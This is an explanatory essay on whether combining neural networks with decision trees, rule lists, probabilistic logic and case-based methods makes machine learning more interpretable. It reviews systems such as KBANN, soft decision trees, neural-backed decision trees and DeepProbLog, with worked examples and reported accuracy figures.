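# Do hybrids of neural networks with symbolic, Bayesian and instance-based methods make machine learning more interpretable?

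## What is being combined, and what would count as a gain in interpretability

A neural network is a machine-learning model built from many simple units joined by weighted links. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of known examples. Networks are often the most accurate models available, especially for images, sound and text, but they are hard to interpret because thousands or billions of weights give a person almost no idea why the network produced a particular output. Models that use a short list of rules, a table of probabilities or a few similar past cases seem easier to understand. Since the late 1980s, researchers have been building hybrid models, in which a network and one of these other models jointly produce the prediction. Many of these researchers have hoped to combine the network's accuracy with the other model's readability.

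Whether hybrids make machine learning more interpretable depends on what interpretability means. Here it means how far a person can understand, predict or check what a model does from what the model shows. A person can have one of these abilities without another. The textbook chapter *Interpretability* gives two common definitions, one about understanding the cause of a decision and the other about consistently predicting the model's result. Someone who has watched a model for long enough may be able to predict its results without understanding what causes them.

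### Four families of model

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared methods from all four families for predicting which pneumonia patients were in danger of dying, so that hospitals could admit those patients and send the others home with antibiotics. The candidates included neural nets, rule-based learning, Bayesian methods and k-nearest neighbour (Caruana, 2017, *Transparent ML*).

A single unit in a neural network can sometimes be read as a rule. Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* gives the example of a unit with seven incoming links, three with weights near 6.1 and four with weights near 1.1. The unit becomes active when the weights on its switched-on inputs add up to more than 10.9. One strong link plus all four weak ones comes to only 10.5, while any two strong links come to 12.2. So the weak links never matter, and the unit amounts to the easily read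 rule "at least two of these three". But ordinary training does not group weights this neatly, and in a larger network most units take their inputs from other units, which have no names, so a person can see every number in the model and still be unable to say what it does.

A rule states a condition and a conclusion, and a decision tree arranges conditions in branches, so that each patient follows one path from the root to a prediction. The rule learner in the pneumonia study found that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Any doctor can read that rule and would object to it. Caruana explains that the pattern was real. Hospitals treated asthmatic pneumonia patients as very high risk, often in intensive care, and these patients tended to seek help sooner, so fewer of them died. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have removed the treatment that made it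 true. The neural nets were the most accurate models in the study, but the researchers used logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the patient's features, because they could not see whether the nets had picked up the same pattern.

A Bayesian model starts from a probability and revises it using evidence. For example, roughly 10% of pneumonia patients die. Suppose, using two invented figures, that some sign appears in 60% of those who die and 20% of those who survive. For a patient with the sign, the probability of death becomes 0.1 × 0.6 divided by (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 25%. This revised probability is called the posterior. In a larger model, the posterior is a distribution over the unknown quantities. A person can read off the starting probability, the strength of each piece of evidence and the remaining uncertainty. They can still read these parts when dozens of variables interact,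 but few people could redo the calculation.

Nearest-neighbour methods store past cases and compare new ones with them. To judge a new patient, the method might find the five most similar patients on record and predict survival if four of them survived. Kernel methods are a smoother version. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are, and the prediction is a weighted sum of these scores over stored examples. The reader can inspect actual cases, which is how doctors often reason. But these methods give no general statement of what the model does, and the distance function or kernel determines why these five patients count as similar. Whether the cases explain anything also depends on whether a person can take one in, which is much easier when a patient is described by four facts than by four hundred.

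The division into families follows Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, who sorts the field into rival "tribes". In his slides *Machine Learning and Intelligence*, he matches each tribe with the problem it handles best. Symbolists compose knowledge out of smaller pieces, connectionists work out which weights are responsible for an error, Bayesians deal with uncertainty and analogizers with similarity. (A fifth tribe, the evolutionaries, breeds programs by simulated selection.) Domingos wants one algorithm that solves all of these problems. In *The Five Tribes of Machine Learning* (2015), he offers Markov logic networks, which define probabilities over states of the world by attaching weights to logical formulas, as a step towards it. His later tensor logic has the same aim. Readability is at most a side benefit of this universal learner, so his scheme by itself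 gives no reason to expect that a combination of tribes will be easier to read than its least readable member.

### The first hybrids

*Perceptron Trees* (Utgoff, 1988) combined decision trees with perceptrons, an early and very simple kind of neural network. *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (Shavlik, 1994), a review of the first few years of such work, also mentions looser couplings in which symbolic methods handle the high-level decisions and networks the low-level ones. Shavlik's own group combined the two more closely. In *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences*, Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik (1990) used a system called KBANN to compile a set of roughly correct rules into a network. The rules were for recognising splice junctions, the boundaries at which a cell cuts and rejoins genetic sequence. Nearly every unit in the network corresponded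 to a term in the rules. Links that mirrored a rule got heavy weights, and extra links with almost no weight allowed some revision of the rules during training. Before training, the network gave exactly the same answers as the rules.

Towell and Shavlik then added a method for extracting rules from the trained network. Their reason was interpretability. Without such a method, they wrote, finding out why a network makes a particular decision "is all but impossible". Their starting rules classified 50% of the examples correctly on one DNA task and 61% on the other. The extracted rules did much better, and on unseen examples they were at least as accurate as the networks they came from. The evidence that the rules were readable was weaker, since it came from Towell and Shavlik's own inspection. They found the rules "somewhat murky" (several still contained decimal weights and thresholds) but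 vastly more comprehensible than the original network of 3,000 links. That is surely right, but a network that size is an easy comparison to beat, and they report no test in which a biologist used the rules.

The short history of the field in *CPUNeSy* (2026) highlights a later system, CILP (d'Avila Garcez and Zaverucha, 1999), which used recurrent networks (networks with feedback loops) to approximate how a logic program applies its rules repeatedly until nothing new follows.

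### Why people build them

Towell and Shavlik wanted to trace a decision. A second motive for building hybrids is to escape the trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility. Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015) describe its usual form in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*: boosted trees, random forests and neural nets are accurate but usually unintelligible, while logistic regression, naive Bayes (a simple Bayesian classifier) and single decision trees are intelligible but often significantly less accurate. If this trade-off holds, a hybrid might avoid it.

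Another motive for building hybrids is to use prior knowledge, which need not make a model easier to read. Shavlik reports that networks initialised from rules trained faster than standard ones and, more importantly, generalised better to new examples. In *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) argue that injecting symbolic knowledge into a network reduces uncertainty about its behaviour so much that explicit explanations become unnecessary, because people can be confident that the network will respect the rules. This conflates knowing that a network obeys a rule with understanding how it reaches its answers. A network may always obey a rule about drug doses, and a doctor may be glad of it, while everything else about how it reaches its answer remains as opaque as before. Whether it always obeys the rule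 also depends on how the designers put the rule in.

Another gain would be the ability to correct a model. Caruana and colleagues want models that people can "understand, validate, edit, and trust". Editing is the most demanding of these, because the model must have a part that a person can change with a predictable effect. Garouani and colleagues complain that most explanation methods explain why a model made a prediction but don't give developers anything to act on. A hybrid with an explicit rule gives them something to delete, but deleting it may not remove the behaviour if the network can reach the same answer by a different route.

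The same paper cites regulated industries such as healthcare and finance, where firms may have to document how a model decides. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, noted that the European Union's data-protection rules called for an explanation but not an interpretable model, and that it was unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. A system built to meet documentation requirements may therefore do so without helping anyone understand what the model computes.

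### Senses of the word

These motives call for different properties. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) separates several of these properties and argues that the research literature has used one word for all of them.

Simulatability is the strictest criterion. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. For trees, this can mean following a single prediction or understanding the whole model. A tree can have thousands of nodes while any single prediction passes through only ten of them, so a reader can follow each prediction without understanding the whole tree.

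Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation of its own. A tree node that picks out patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150 qualifies. The inputs have to be meaningful too, which rules out models that run on heavily engineered or anonymous features. Even then Lipton urges caution: in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity. (A further sense, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure, for instance whether one can prove that it converges to a unique solution.)

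Post-hoc explanation, by contrast, uses a separate method to produce an account of the model after training, such as a sentence, a heat map over an image or a list of similar examples. Such an account can be useful without describing the model's mechanism, and Lipton points out that people are interpretable only in this sense. It can also mislead, particularly if the method's designers have tuned it to please users.

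These distinctions matter for hybrids because many have a neural front end, a network that turns raw input into features or symbols, with a readable part on top. If the readable part is a tree with seven nodes, the system is simulatable from the features onward but not from the pixels onward. If the features have no names, the system is not even decomposable, although the diagram in the paper will look like a tree that a doctor could use. So the claim that a model is interpretable because it ends in a decision tree is incomplete until someone specifies which sense of "interpretable" is meant and which part of the system it covers. Lipton asks more generally that any claim about interpretability fix a specific definition.

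### Three levels of evidence

Once interpretability has been defined, it still has to be measured, and *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts the ways of doing so by how much they involve people.

The cheapest involves nobody. Researchers choose a computed proxy, such as the depth of a tree or the number of rules, and show that their model scores well on it. Rudin's preferred way of learning rule lists has such a proxy built in. It looks for the model that minimises

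$$\text{share of training examples misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{size},$$

where size is the number of rules and λ is the price of a rule. With λ at 0.01, an additional rule earns its place only if it cuts the training error by at least one percentage point. The reasoning behind the penalty is that people can hold about seven things in mind at once. That is plausible, but the formula counts rules and measures no reader. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept proxies once experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question, and they doubt that researchers can skip that step by declaring a class of models interpretable. They also ask how one would compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes (stored examples, or parts of them, that serve for comparison). Anyone choosing between a tree hybrid and a nearest-neighbour hybrid faces just this problem,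 and no count of parts settles it.

At the next level, people do simplified tasks. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they say what change to the input would alter the result. A third task, choosing the better of two explanations, is easier to run but probably measures taste in part. Lay volunteers can do these tasks, which keeps the cost down.

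The most expensive level tests the model with its intended users doing their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses, and measures whether they catch more errors or make better decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that a good baseline is how much an explanation written by a human helps another human with the same task. Success at this level is strong evidence for that task and those users but weaker evidence for others, because someone deciding at a bedside has minutes, while a scientist studying a large dataset may have days. Experiments at either of these two levels are scarce in the literature on hybrids.

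### Compared with what

Whether a hybrid is more interpretable depends on what it is compared with. There are three natural comparisons, and a hybrid may be more interpretable than one alternative but less interpretable than another.

Comparing a hybrid with the same network on its own is the weakest test, because nearly any hybrid gives people more to inspect. The test is still worth running with people, since having more to inspect doesn't always help them understand. Towell and Shavlik also used this comparison to judge their rules.

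The second comparator is the network with a post-hoc explanation. Fidelity is how often an extracted tree or rule set gives the same output as the model it came from, while faithfulness is whether an explanation describes the computation that produced the output. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, not race. Because those features correlate with race in the data, an explanation that uses race could match the model's predictions very well. It would have high fidelity but be false about how the model works. Fidelity is also limited, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. Heat maps leave out even more. Rudin reproduces a case in which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look essentially identical. A hybrid that actually computes its answer through its rules or prototypes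 has an advantage in faithfulness, at least for that part of the computation.

The hardest baseline for a hybrid to beat is a readable model with no neural network. A hybrid is seldom easier to read than its readable half would be on plainly named inputs, so the case for using it has to rest on accuracy. Rudin argues that people doing high-stakes work should start from models that are readable by design, and that the supposed trade-off with accuracy is a myth when the data are a table of meaningful features. The best-known example is a list of three rules that predicts re-arrest within two years for males aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three priors, and predicts no re-arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, it did about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts that needs more than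 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms that long will contain at least one mistake.

COMPAS is weaker evidence about neural networks than its fame suggests. As Rudin says, experts designed it by hand, and it would probably be readable if its owner published it. Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid is better evidence. The algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and being able to read the results let the team find faults in the data and improve accuracy by more than any change of algorithm did. Neural nets won on the pneumonia problem in the 1990s, but according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, newer additive models, which sum a separate curve for each feature, appear to match neural nets on healthcare problems and can still be inspected and edited.

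Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces a black-box model should have to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The same rule would suit papers on hybrids. Rudin's argument for readable models counts against hybrids mainly on tabular data. For images, Rudin grants that deep learning brings major gains and suggests building some interpretability into the network itself, for example by having it compare new cases with past ones. Such a network is a hybrid, so on images the argument comes closer to supporting hybrids.

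The reply to Rudin is that readable form does not ensure understanding, a point Lipton had largely set out two years earlier. Lipton denies that linear models, rule systems or trees are intrinsically interpretable, since a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Rudin would concede much of this. She sees no use for trees with 200 conditions where five would do, and holds that interpretability has no single definition across domains. The remaining dispute is over how much a model's small size helps people understand it. The asthma rule was as short as a rule can be, yet seeing what was wrong with it took medical knowledge from outside the model. The rule learner also missed similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease, which came to light only with the later additive model. Caruana's group now believes that the 1990s network had learned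 them too.

Rules in a hybrid pose a difficulty that a plain rule list does not, because their terms may name network units whose meanings may shift during training. Towell and Shavlik assumed that training did not significantly change these meanings, and they reported that inspecting their trained networks supported the assumption. Shavlik still listed this as an open problem in 1994, because the original labels fit the extracted rules only if training preserves the match between symbols and units.

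## Neural networks joined to decision trees and rule lists

Labels cannot drift in a decision tree whose branches test plainly named inputs, such as a patient's age. But images have no such inputs, and even on tabular data a single tree is often less accurate than a network. Researchers have tried to solve these problems in three main ways. They train a tree to imitate a network, rebuild the end of a network as a tree, or use a list of rules for some inputs and the network for the rest.

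### Trees that imitate a network

Training simpler models to imitate neural networks is about as old as the first hybrids. In a survey of the field, Li, Song and colleagues (2022) describe TREPAN, an algorithm from the 1990s that uses a trained network to label examples and then grows a decision tree from them. At each step it chooses the split with the most potential to raise the tree's fidelity to the network.

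Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used graded splits instead of yes-or-no ones. Each inner node *i* has a filter **w**ᵢ, with one weight for every pixel, and a constant *b*ᵢ. An image **x** goes right with probability

$$p_i(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{w}_i + b_i),$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and it goes left with the remaining probability. Each leaf stores a fixed set of probabilities for the possible answers. Multiplying the branch probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching its leaf, and the tree outputs whatever the most probable leaf has stored.

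On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a soft tree trained on the true labels reached 94.45% accuracy. Adding a neural network's predictions to the training targets raised this to 96.76%, compared with 99.21% for the network itself. Imitation closed about half the gap, but the tree still made about four times as many errors as the network. On a dataset of capital letters, imitation closed less of the gap, raising accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, compared with 95.9% for the networks being imitated.

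Some of the filters are easy to read. In a small tree for digits, one node only has to separate 3s from 8s, and its filter detects ink in the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. In a tree for the game Connect Four, the first filter separates games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre. Frosst and Hinton chose these examples themselves and report no test with other readers. Averaging over all the leaves was marginally more accurate, but they gave up that gain because any explanation would then have involved every filter in the tree.

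The network plays no part once training is over, so a soft tree is a readable model that a network has helped to train. Li and colleagues class this kind of imitation as "non-hybrid". The filters a reader sees in the tree are the ones that produce its prediction, so they explain the tree faithfully. But they don't explain how the network reached its own answers, because the tree works in a completely different way.

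Graded splits cause trouble when people want an ordinary tree at the end. Much of the recent work on this comes from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. A soft tree can learn this way because small changes to its weights change its behaviour smoothly. Researchers then harden it, replacing each graded split with a yes-or-no test. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that the hardened tree can perform much worse. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) report that the average reward on CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, fell from 500 to 128 after hardening.

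The loss is avoidable, at least on easy problems. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, Moayyedi and Yang (2026) divide the input to σ by a temperature. Lowering the temperature makes the splits sharper. They tested this on an artificial problem with two features and four classes. With the temperature fixed at 1, hardening cut accuracy from 90.35% to 83.10%. When they lowered the temperature gradually from 1 to 0.01 during training, hardening cut accuracy only from 91.85% to 91.80%. However, this tree had 63 inner nodes, and they concede that a soft tree of that size offers little or no interpretability. They can shrink it by penalising large weights and pruning branches that no input can reach. Marton and colleagues avoid hardening with SYMPOL, a system that trains a tree that tests one feature at a time from the start. Its trees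 average about 50 nodes.

How well a tree performs relative to the network it imitates depends on the task. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports results for trees copied from trained networks, with a maximum size of 1,024. On CartPole, the tree scored 488 and the network 500. On one version of a lunar-landing task, the tree scored 233 and the network 149. On HalfCheetah, where the goal is to make a simulated animal run, the tree scored 5,023 and the network 8,898. Even when a tree performs well, a person can simulate one near the maximum size only one decision at a time.

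### The exact copy

Many networks can also be written exactly as decision trees. Most modern networks use ReLU units or similar ones. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Each unit is therefore either on or off, and for any given set of units that are on, the whole network reduces to a single weighted sum of its inputs.

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has a decision tree that gives the same output on every input. For example, a network might have inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ and two ReLU units. The first unit computes *x*₁ − *x*₂, the second computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, and the output is the first plus twice the second. The equivalent tree tests whether *x*₁ is greater than *x*₂ and whether *x*₁ + *x*₂ is greater than 1. If both are true, the output is 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2. If only the first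 is true, it is *x*₁ − *x*₂; if only the second is true, it is 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ − 2; and if neither is true, it is zero. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) gives an algorithm for building such trees from networks that control machines.

The difficulty is that the trees can be very large. Every extra unit can double the number of leaves, so 20 units can produce more than a million and 300 units about 10⁹⁰. Many combinations of on and off never occur, which keeps the real tree smaller, but finding and storing all those that do is still a challenge. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) presents an architecture in which *M* units are enough to represent a tree with 2^*M* leaves. Each test in these trees also combines many inputs. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*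 (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) extends the conversion to networks for images and sequences, but describes the resulting trees as "possibly too complex to understand". The paper uses the trees to compute how much each input matters, which also provides a way to check other explanation methods, and finds that popular methods give different results.

This result shows that tree form alone does not make a model interpretable. The giant tree reproduces the network's outputs exactly and applies its tests one at a time, yet it is no easier to understand than the network. If a small tree helps people, it must be because it has few tests and those tests mean something to the reader.

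A tree that tests one named feature at a time can also be large. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes Deep Neural Decision Trees, an earlier design that sorts every feature into bins and gives each combination of bins its own leaf. With two bins for each of 20 features, the tree again has more than a million leaves.

Converting a tree into a network is much easier than the reverse. *Editable XAI* (2026) describes a system that turns a user's tree into a matching network, with units for the tree's tests in one layer and units for its branches in the next. The tree accurately describes the network, at least until further training changes the weights. The two may then no longer match, which is the problem Shavlik raised about rules.

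### A tree at the end of a network

Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) observe in *NBDT* that decision trees trained to imitate a neural network do poorly on standard sets of photographs. Growing an ordinary decision tree on the network's several hundred unnamed features does not work well either. On CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, this cut the accuracy of ResNet18, a common image network, from 75.92% to 64.45%.

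Their neural-backed decision tree (NBDT) uses the network's last layer instead. That layer holds one weight vector **w**ₖ for each class *k*, and it scores the class by multiplying **w**ₖ with the image's features **x**, entry by entry, and adding the results. The method builds the tree from these vectors as follows.

1. Make every class a leaf, with **w**ₖ as its vector.
2. Scale the vectors to the same length and cluster them. Join the closest two under a parent, then the next closest pair of classes or groups, and carry on until everything hangs from one root. A hundred classes give 99 inner nodes.
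3. Give every inner node the average of the class vectors below it.
4. At each node, score the children against **x** in the same way as the classes, and turn the scores into probabilities that add up to one.
5. For each class, multiply the probabilities along the path *P*ₖ from the root to its leaf:

$$p(k) = \prod_{i \in P_k} p(\text{next node on the path} \mid i).$$

The prediction is the class with the largest *p*(*k*).

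Nothing in ordinary training encourages the averaged vectors to be useful, so Wan and colleagues add a second term to the quantity that training minimises, which they call the tree supervision loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_t\,\mathrm{CE}(\text{network's class probabilities}) + \omega_t\,\mathrm{CE}(\text{path probabilities}).$$

Cross-entropy (CE) is large when the correct class gets a low probability. During training, β shrinks while ω, the weight on the tree's term, grows from zero, because the class vectors are meaningless early on. With ResNet18 on CIFAR100, the NBDT scores 61.93% without the tree's term and 77.09% with it, so the network has to change to suit the tree.

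The best-known result is that an NBDT loses almost no accuracy. With WideResNet, a larger network, it scored 82.97% on CIFAR100, against 82.09% for the plain network. With EfficientNet, it scored 76.60% on ImageNet, a much larger collection, against 77.23% for the plain network. The table also gives the paper's results for the network retrained with the tree supervision loss but used without the tree, and for the tree read in the classic way, taking the more likely branch at each node.

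| Data and network | Plain network | Retrained, no tree | NBDT | NBDT, likelier branch at each node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100, WideResNet | 82.09% | 82.87% | 82.97% | 82.21% |
| CIFAR100, ResNet18 | 75.92% | 76.96% | 77.09% | 74.29% |
| TinyImageNet, WideResNet | 67.65% | 68.51% | 67.72% | 64.39% |

Nearly all of the gain on CIFAR100 comes from the retraining, since the retrained network does almost as well without the tree. On TinyImageNet the tree lowers accuracy by 0.8 points, a small loss and much smaller than in earlier tree hybrids.

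The tree loses little accuracy partly because it only regroups the network's final scores. Each inner node's vector is the average of the vectors for the classes below it, so the node's score is the mean of those classes' scores. Suppose the network gives cat 6, dog 4, ship 3 and truck 1. A node that separates cat and dog from ship and truck compares a mean of 5 with a mean of 2 and assigns about 95% of the probability to the animals. The node has no separate detector for animals. A person could do this arithmetic, but the computation from pixels to scores is as opaque as before.

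The tree supervision loss seems to make the groups more coherent. Wan and colleagues tested a model trained on CIFAR10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR100, on images from classes it had never seen. The node that separates animals from vehicles sorted 74.79% of the images correctly, while the plain network picked a class of the right kind for 66.08%.

### When the winning path is not the likely one

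Multiplying probabilities along whole paths is called soft inference, and taking the likelier branch at each node is called hard inference. They can disagree. Suppose the root gives 0.45 to the left and 0.55 to the right. The left node then splits 0.95 to 0.05, and the right node 0.6 to 0.4. The four leaves get

- 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.4275 and 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.0225 on the left,
- 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33 and 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22 on the right.

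Soft inference selects the first leaf, which has a probability of 0.4275. A reader who starts at the root and follows the more likely branch at each node goes right and ends at the leaf with a probability of 0.33.

Wan and colleagues value soft inference because a confident decision lower in the tree can make up for a doubtful one at the top. But this weakens the path as an explanation. The path to the winning leaf, which is also what they showed people in their user surveys, begins with a step that had a probability of only 0.45, and a reader can't see from it why that leaf won. It won because the probability in the other half of the tree was more evenly divided. If the right node had split 0.8 to 0.2, its better leaf would have reached 0.44 and won, although nothing on the left had changed. A complete explanation has to compare all the leaves, and a tree for CIFAR100 has a hundred.

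Frosst and Hinton's tree is open to the same objection, because it also picks the most probable of all its leaves. But they included a way to sharpen the splits, which makes disagreements rarer.

The table puts a lower limit on how often this happens. With WideResNet on TinyImageNet, the two ways of reading the tree differ by 3.3 points in accuracy, so they must give different answers for at least 3.3% of the images. The real share could be higher, since they can also disagree when both are wrong. A designer who wants the path to be the whole explanation can use hard inference and accept some loss of accuracy. On CIFAR100 with WideResNet the loss is less than one point, which seems acceptable where people will rely on the path.

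### Where the node names come from

Wan and colleagues name an NBDT's inner nodes last, using WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. A node with the leaves "dog" and "cat" below it gets the name of their nearest shared ancestor, "mammal". The names don't affect the computation. A later section discusses the general question this raises about labels.

WordNet's hierarchy of class names could also serve as the tree. With ResNet18 on CIFAR100, this scored 74.08%, three points below the tree built from the network's weights. But people would be less likely to choose the groups in the more accurate tree. WordNet groups birds with cats, while a network may represent birds as more similar to planes because both appear against the sky.

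Some groups have no sensible name. The tree from a weaker network, with 93.64% accuracy on CIFAR10, put frog, cat and airplane together. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that more accurate networks produce more readable trees, but they compared only two networks. Even a tree with sensible groups can be misleading. When they fed photographs of the seashore to a model trained on CIFAR10, 88% went to a branch they describe as vehicles with a blue background, apparently because of the water.

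### Rules that decide some of the inputs

A hybrid can also use rules for some inputs and a black box for the rest. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018) describes a design in which one set of rules identifies positive cases and another identifies negative ones. Cases that no rule covers go to the black box, which can be a neural network or any other model.

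The share of inputs that the rules decide is called the model's transparency. It is 1 for a rule list on its own and 0 for a black box on its own, as *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) defines it. If *S* is a set of cases and Ω is the region that the rules cover, then

$$\text{transparency} = \frac{|\Omega \cap S|}{|S|}.$$

In *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023) let the user set a minimum for this number. Their method then searches for the rules that minimise errors plus a penalty for each rule, much like the formula that Rudin uses for complete rule lists. One of the resulting models, which predicts who has a job from American census data, has four rules. Two of them predict that older women and older people born in the country ("native" in the original rule) do not have a job. Together the four rules decide 73.0% of cases, and the whole model is right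 73.7% of the time.

With this method, the rules could decide about 70% of cases on two of the three datasets before accuracy fell below that of the black box alone. On the third, which concerns re-arrest in Florida, adding rules improved accuracy. Three rules decided 42.7% of those cases, and the whole model was 68.1% accurate. These results measure a trade-off that people usually argue about in general terms. But the black boxes were all ensembles of trees. The method would also accept a neural network, though the 70% figure may not hold for one. All three datasets were also tables of named features, and Rudin's argument suggests that a readable model may be enough for such data without a black box.

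Transparency measures how many cases get a readable decision, but not which people get one. In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) trained about 10,000 models with each of four methods and compared the share of each demographic group that the rules covered. In several settings the gap between groups came close to 1, meaning that the rules covered nearly everyone in one group and nearly no one in another. On the re-arrest data, one method generally gave African-American defendants lower coverage than other groups. The gaps tended to be largest at transparency levels between 0.25 and 0.75, where the rules and the black box each decide a substantial share of cases. Within that range, equally accurate models also often disagreed about whether a given person would get a rule or the black box. Limiting the gap during training narrowed it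 with little effect on accuracy, but did not make individual assignments less arbitrary.

Wielinga and Heyninck (2025), in *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming*, reverse the order. The black box's prediction is used first, and learned rules take over only when its confidence is below 0.6. They tested this on five medical and biological datasets with several black boxes, including a small neural network. The hybrid was significantly more accurate than the network on two datasets, scoring 94.43% against 93.57% on breast cancer and 94.71% against 92.50% on *E. coli* proteins. However, the rules alone scored 94.43% and 95.15% on those two, so anyone who wanted a readable model could have used them without the network. On heart disease the network was much more accurate than the rules, at 80.93% against 74.26%, and the hybrid scored 80.19%.

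This arrangement also gives rules only for the cases in which the network was unsure, and leaves its confident decisions unexplained. The rules are not always easy to follow either. For one heart patient, the hybrid changed the prediction from disease to no disease, but the printed explanation gives reasons why the label "absent" does not apply. This may be a labeling mistake, but a doctor would have to work out which result was meant.

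### Trees with networks inside the tests

*Neurosymbolic Decision Trees* (Möller, Norlander and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer design in which the test at a node can be a plain fact, a neural network's output for an image, or a rule that combines such outputs. For example, a network can identify the ranks of two playing cards from photographs, and a rule can then check whether the first rank is lower. Earlier systems of this type needed people to supply the logical structure, but this one learns which tests to use and in what order. Each prediction sums contributions from every leaf, so a single path is again only part of the explanation.

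The tree can be short and its tests can have ordinary names, which is more than an NBDT offers. But the design doesn't guarantee that a network does what its name suggests. In one of Möller and colleagues' illustrations, a tree predicts whether someone will call the police, and one of its tests is a network called "burglary". The networks learn from the final labels, so in the basic form of the training, a test does well if it comes out true when the police get a call and false when they don't. If most of the burglaries in the training images happened at night, the network could learn to detect darkness, and the tree would look the same. Moayyedi and Yang acknowledge a similar gap in their own framework, where people need separate methods to interpret the features that reach the tree if other layers come before it.

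## Neural networks joined to logic and named concepts

In a neurosymbolic decision tree, neural networks supply truth values for the tests. They can do the same for a whole logic program, in which rules call on other rules. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduces a programming language for this. The language extends ProbLog, an older language that attaches probabilities to facts, with the neural predicate, a logical symbol whose probability comes from a neural network.

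### Adding two handwritten digits

The standard example is a program that receives images of two handwritten digits and has to give their sum. One line of the program links the symbol "digit" to a network that gives each image a probability of being 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The other line defines addition:

`addition(A, B, Sum) :- digit(A, M), digit(B, N), Sum is M + N.`

The sign `:-` means "if". Images A and B have a given sum if A shows a digit M, B shows a digit N, and M plus N equals that sum.

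Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 1 and 0.2 of being a 2. It gives the second image a probability of 0.3 of being a 1 and 0.7 of being a 2. The program finds the probability that the sum is 3 as follows.

1. List the pairs of digits that add up to 3 and have any probability. These are 1 and 2, and 2 and 1.
2. Multiply the probabilities within each pair. The first pair gets 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the second gets 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.
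3. Add the results: 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62.

In the same way, a sum of 2 gets 0.24 and a sum of 4 gets 0.14, so the prediction is 3.

A reader can check every step and see that "1 plus 2" supplies about 90% of the probability. They can also work out what would have changed the answer. If the second image were certainly a 1, the probability of 3 would drop to 0.2 and the prediction would become 2. But the trace begins with 0.8, which comes from a network with about 44,000 parameters, and the program contains no information about which strokes made the first image look like a 1.

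Simple addition works here because an image can't show two digits at once. When several causes can occur together, the program has to avoid counting the same situation twice. In ProbLog's usual example, a burglary has a probability of 0.1, an earthquake has a probability of 0.2, and either one sets off an alarm. The probability of the alarm is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. Adding the two probabilities would give 0.3, which double-counts the case where both occur. ProbLog avoids this by compiling the rules into a circuit of sums and products that counts each possible situation once.

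The number of steps can grow quickly. For two single digits, at most ten pairs give the same sum. For two two-digit numbers, up to 100 pairs do, and for two three-digit numbers, up to 1,000. A thousand products are too many to read, and reading only the largest few gives a partial explanation, much like a single path in a neural-backed decision tree. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2026) compares DeepProbLog with Scallop, a similar system that can use only the most probable derivations. If Scallop kept only the most probable derivation in the example above, it would report 0.56 instead of 0.62, a less exact answer, but the reader would see everything that went into it.

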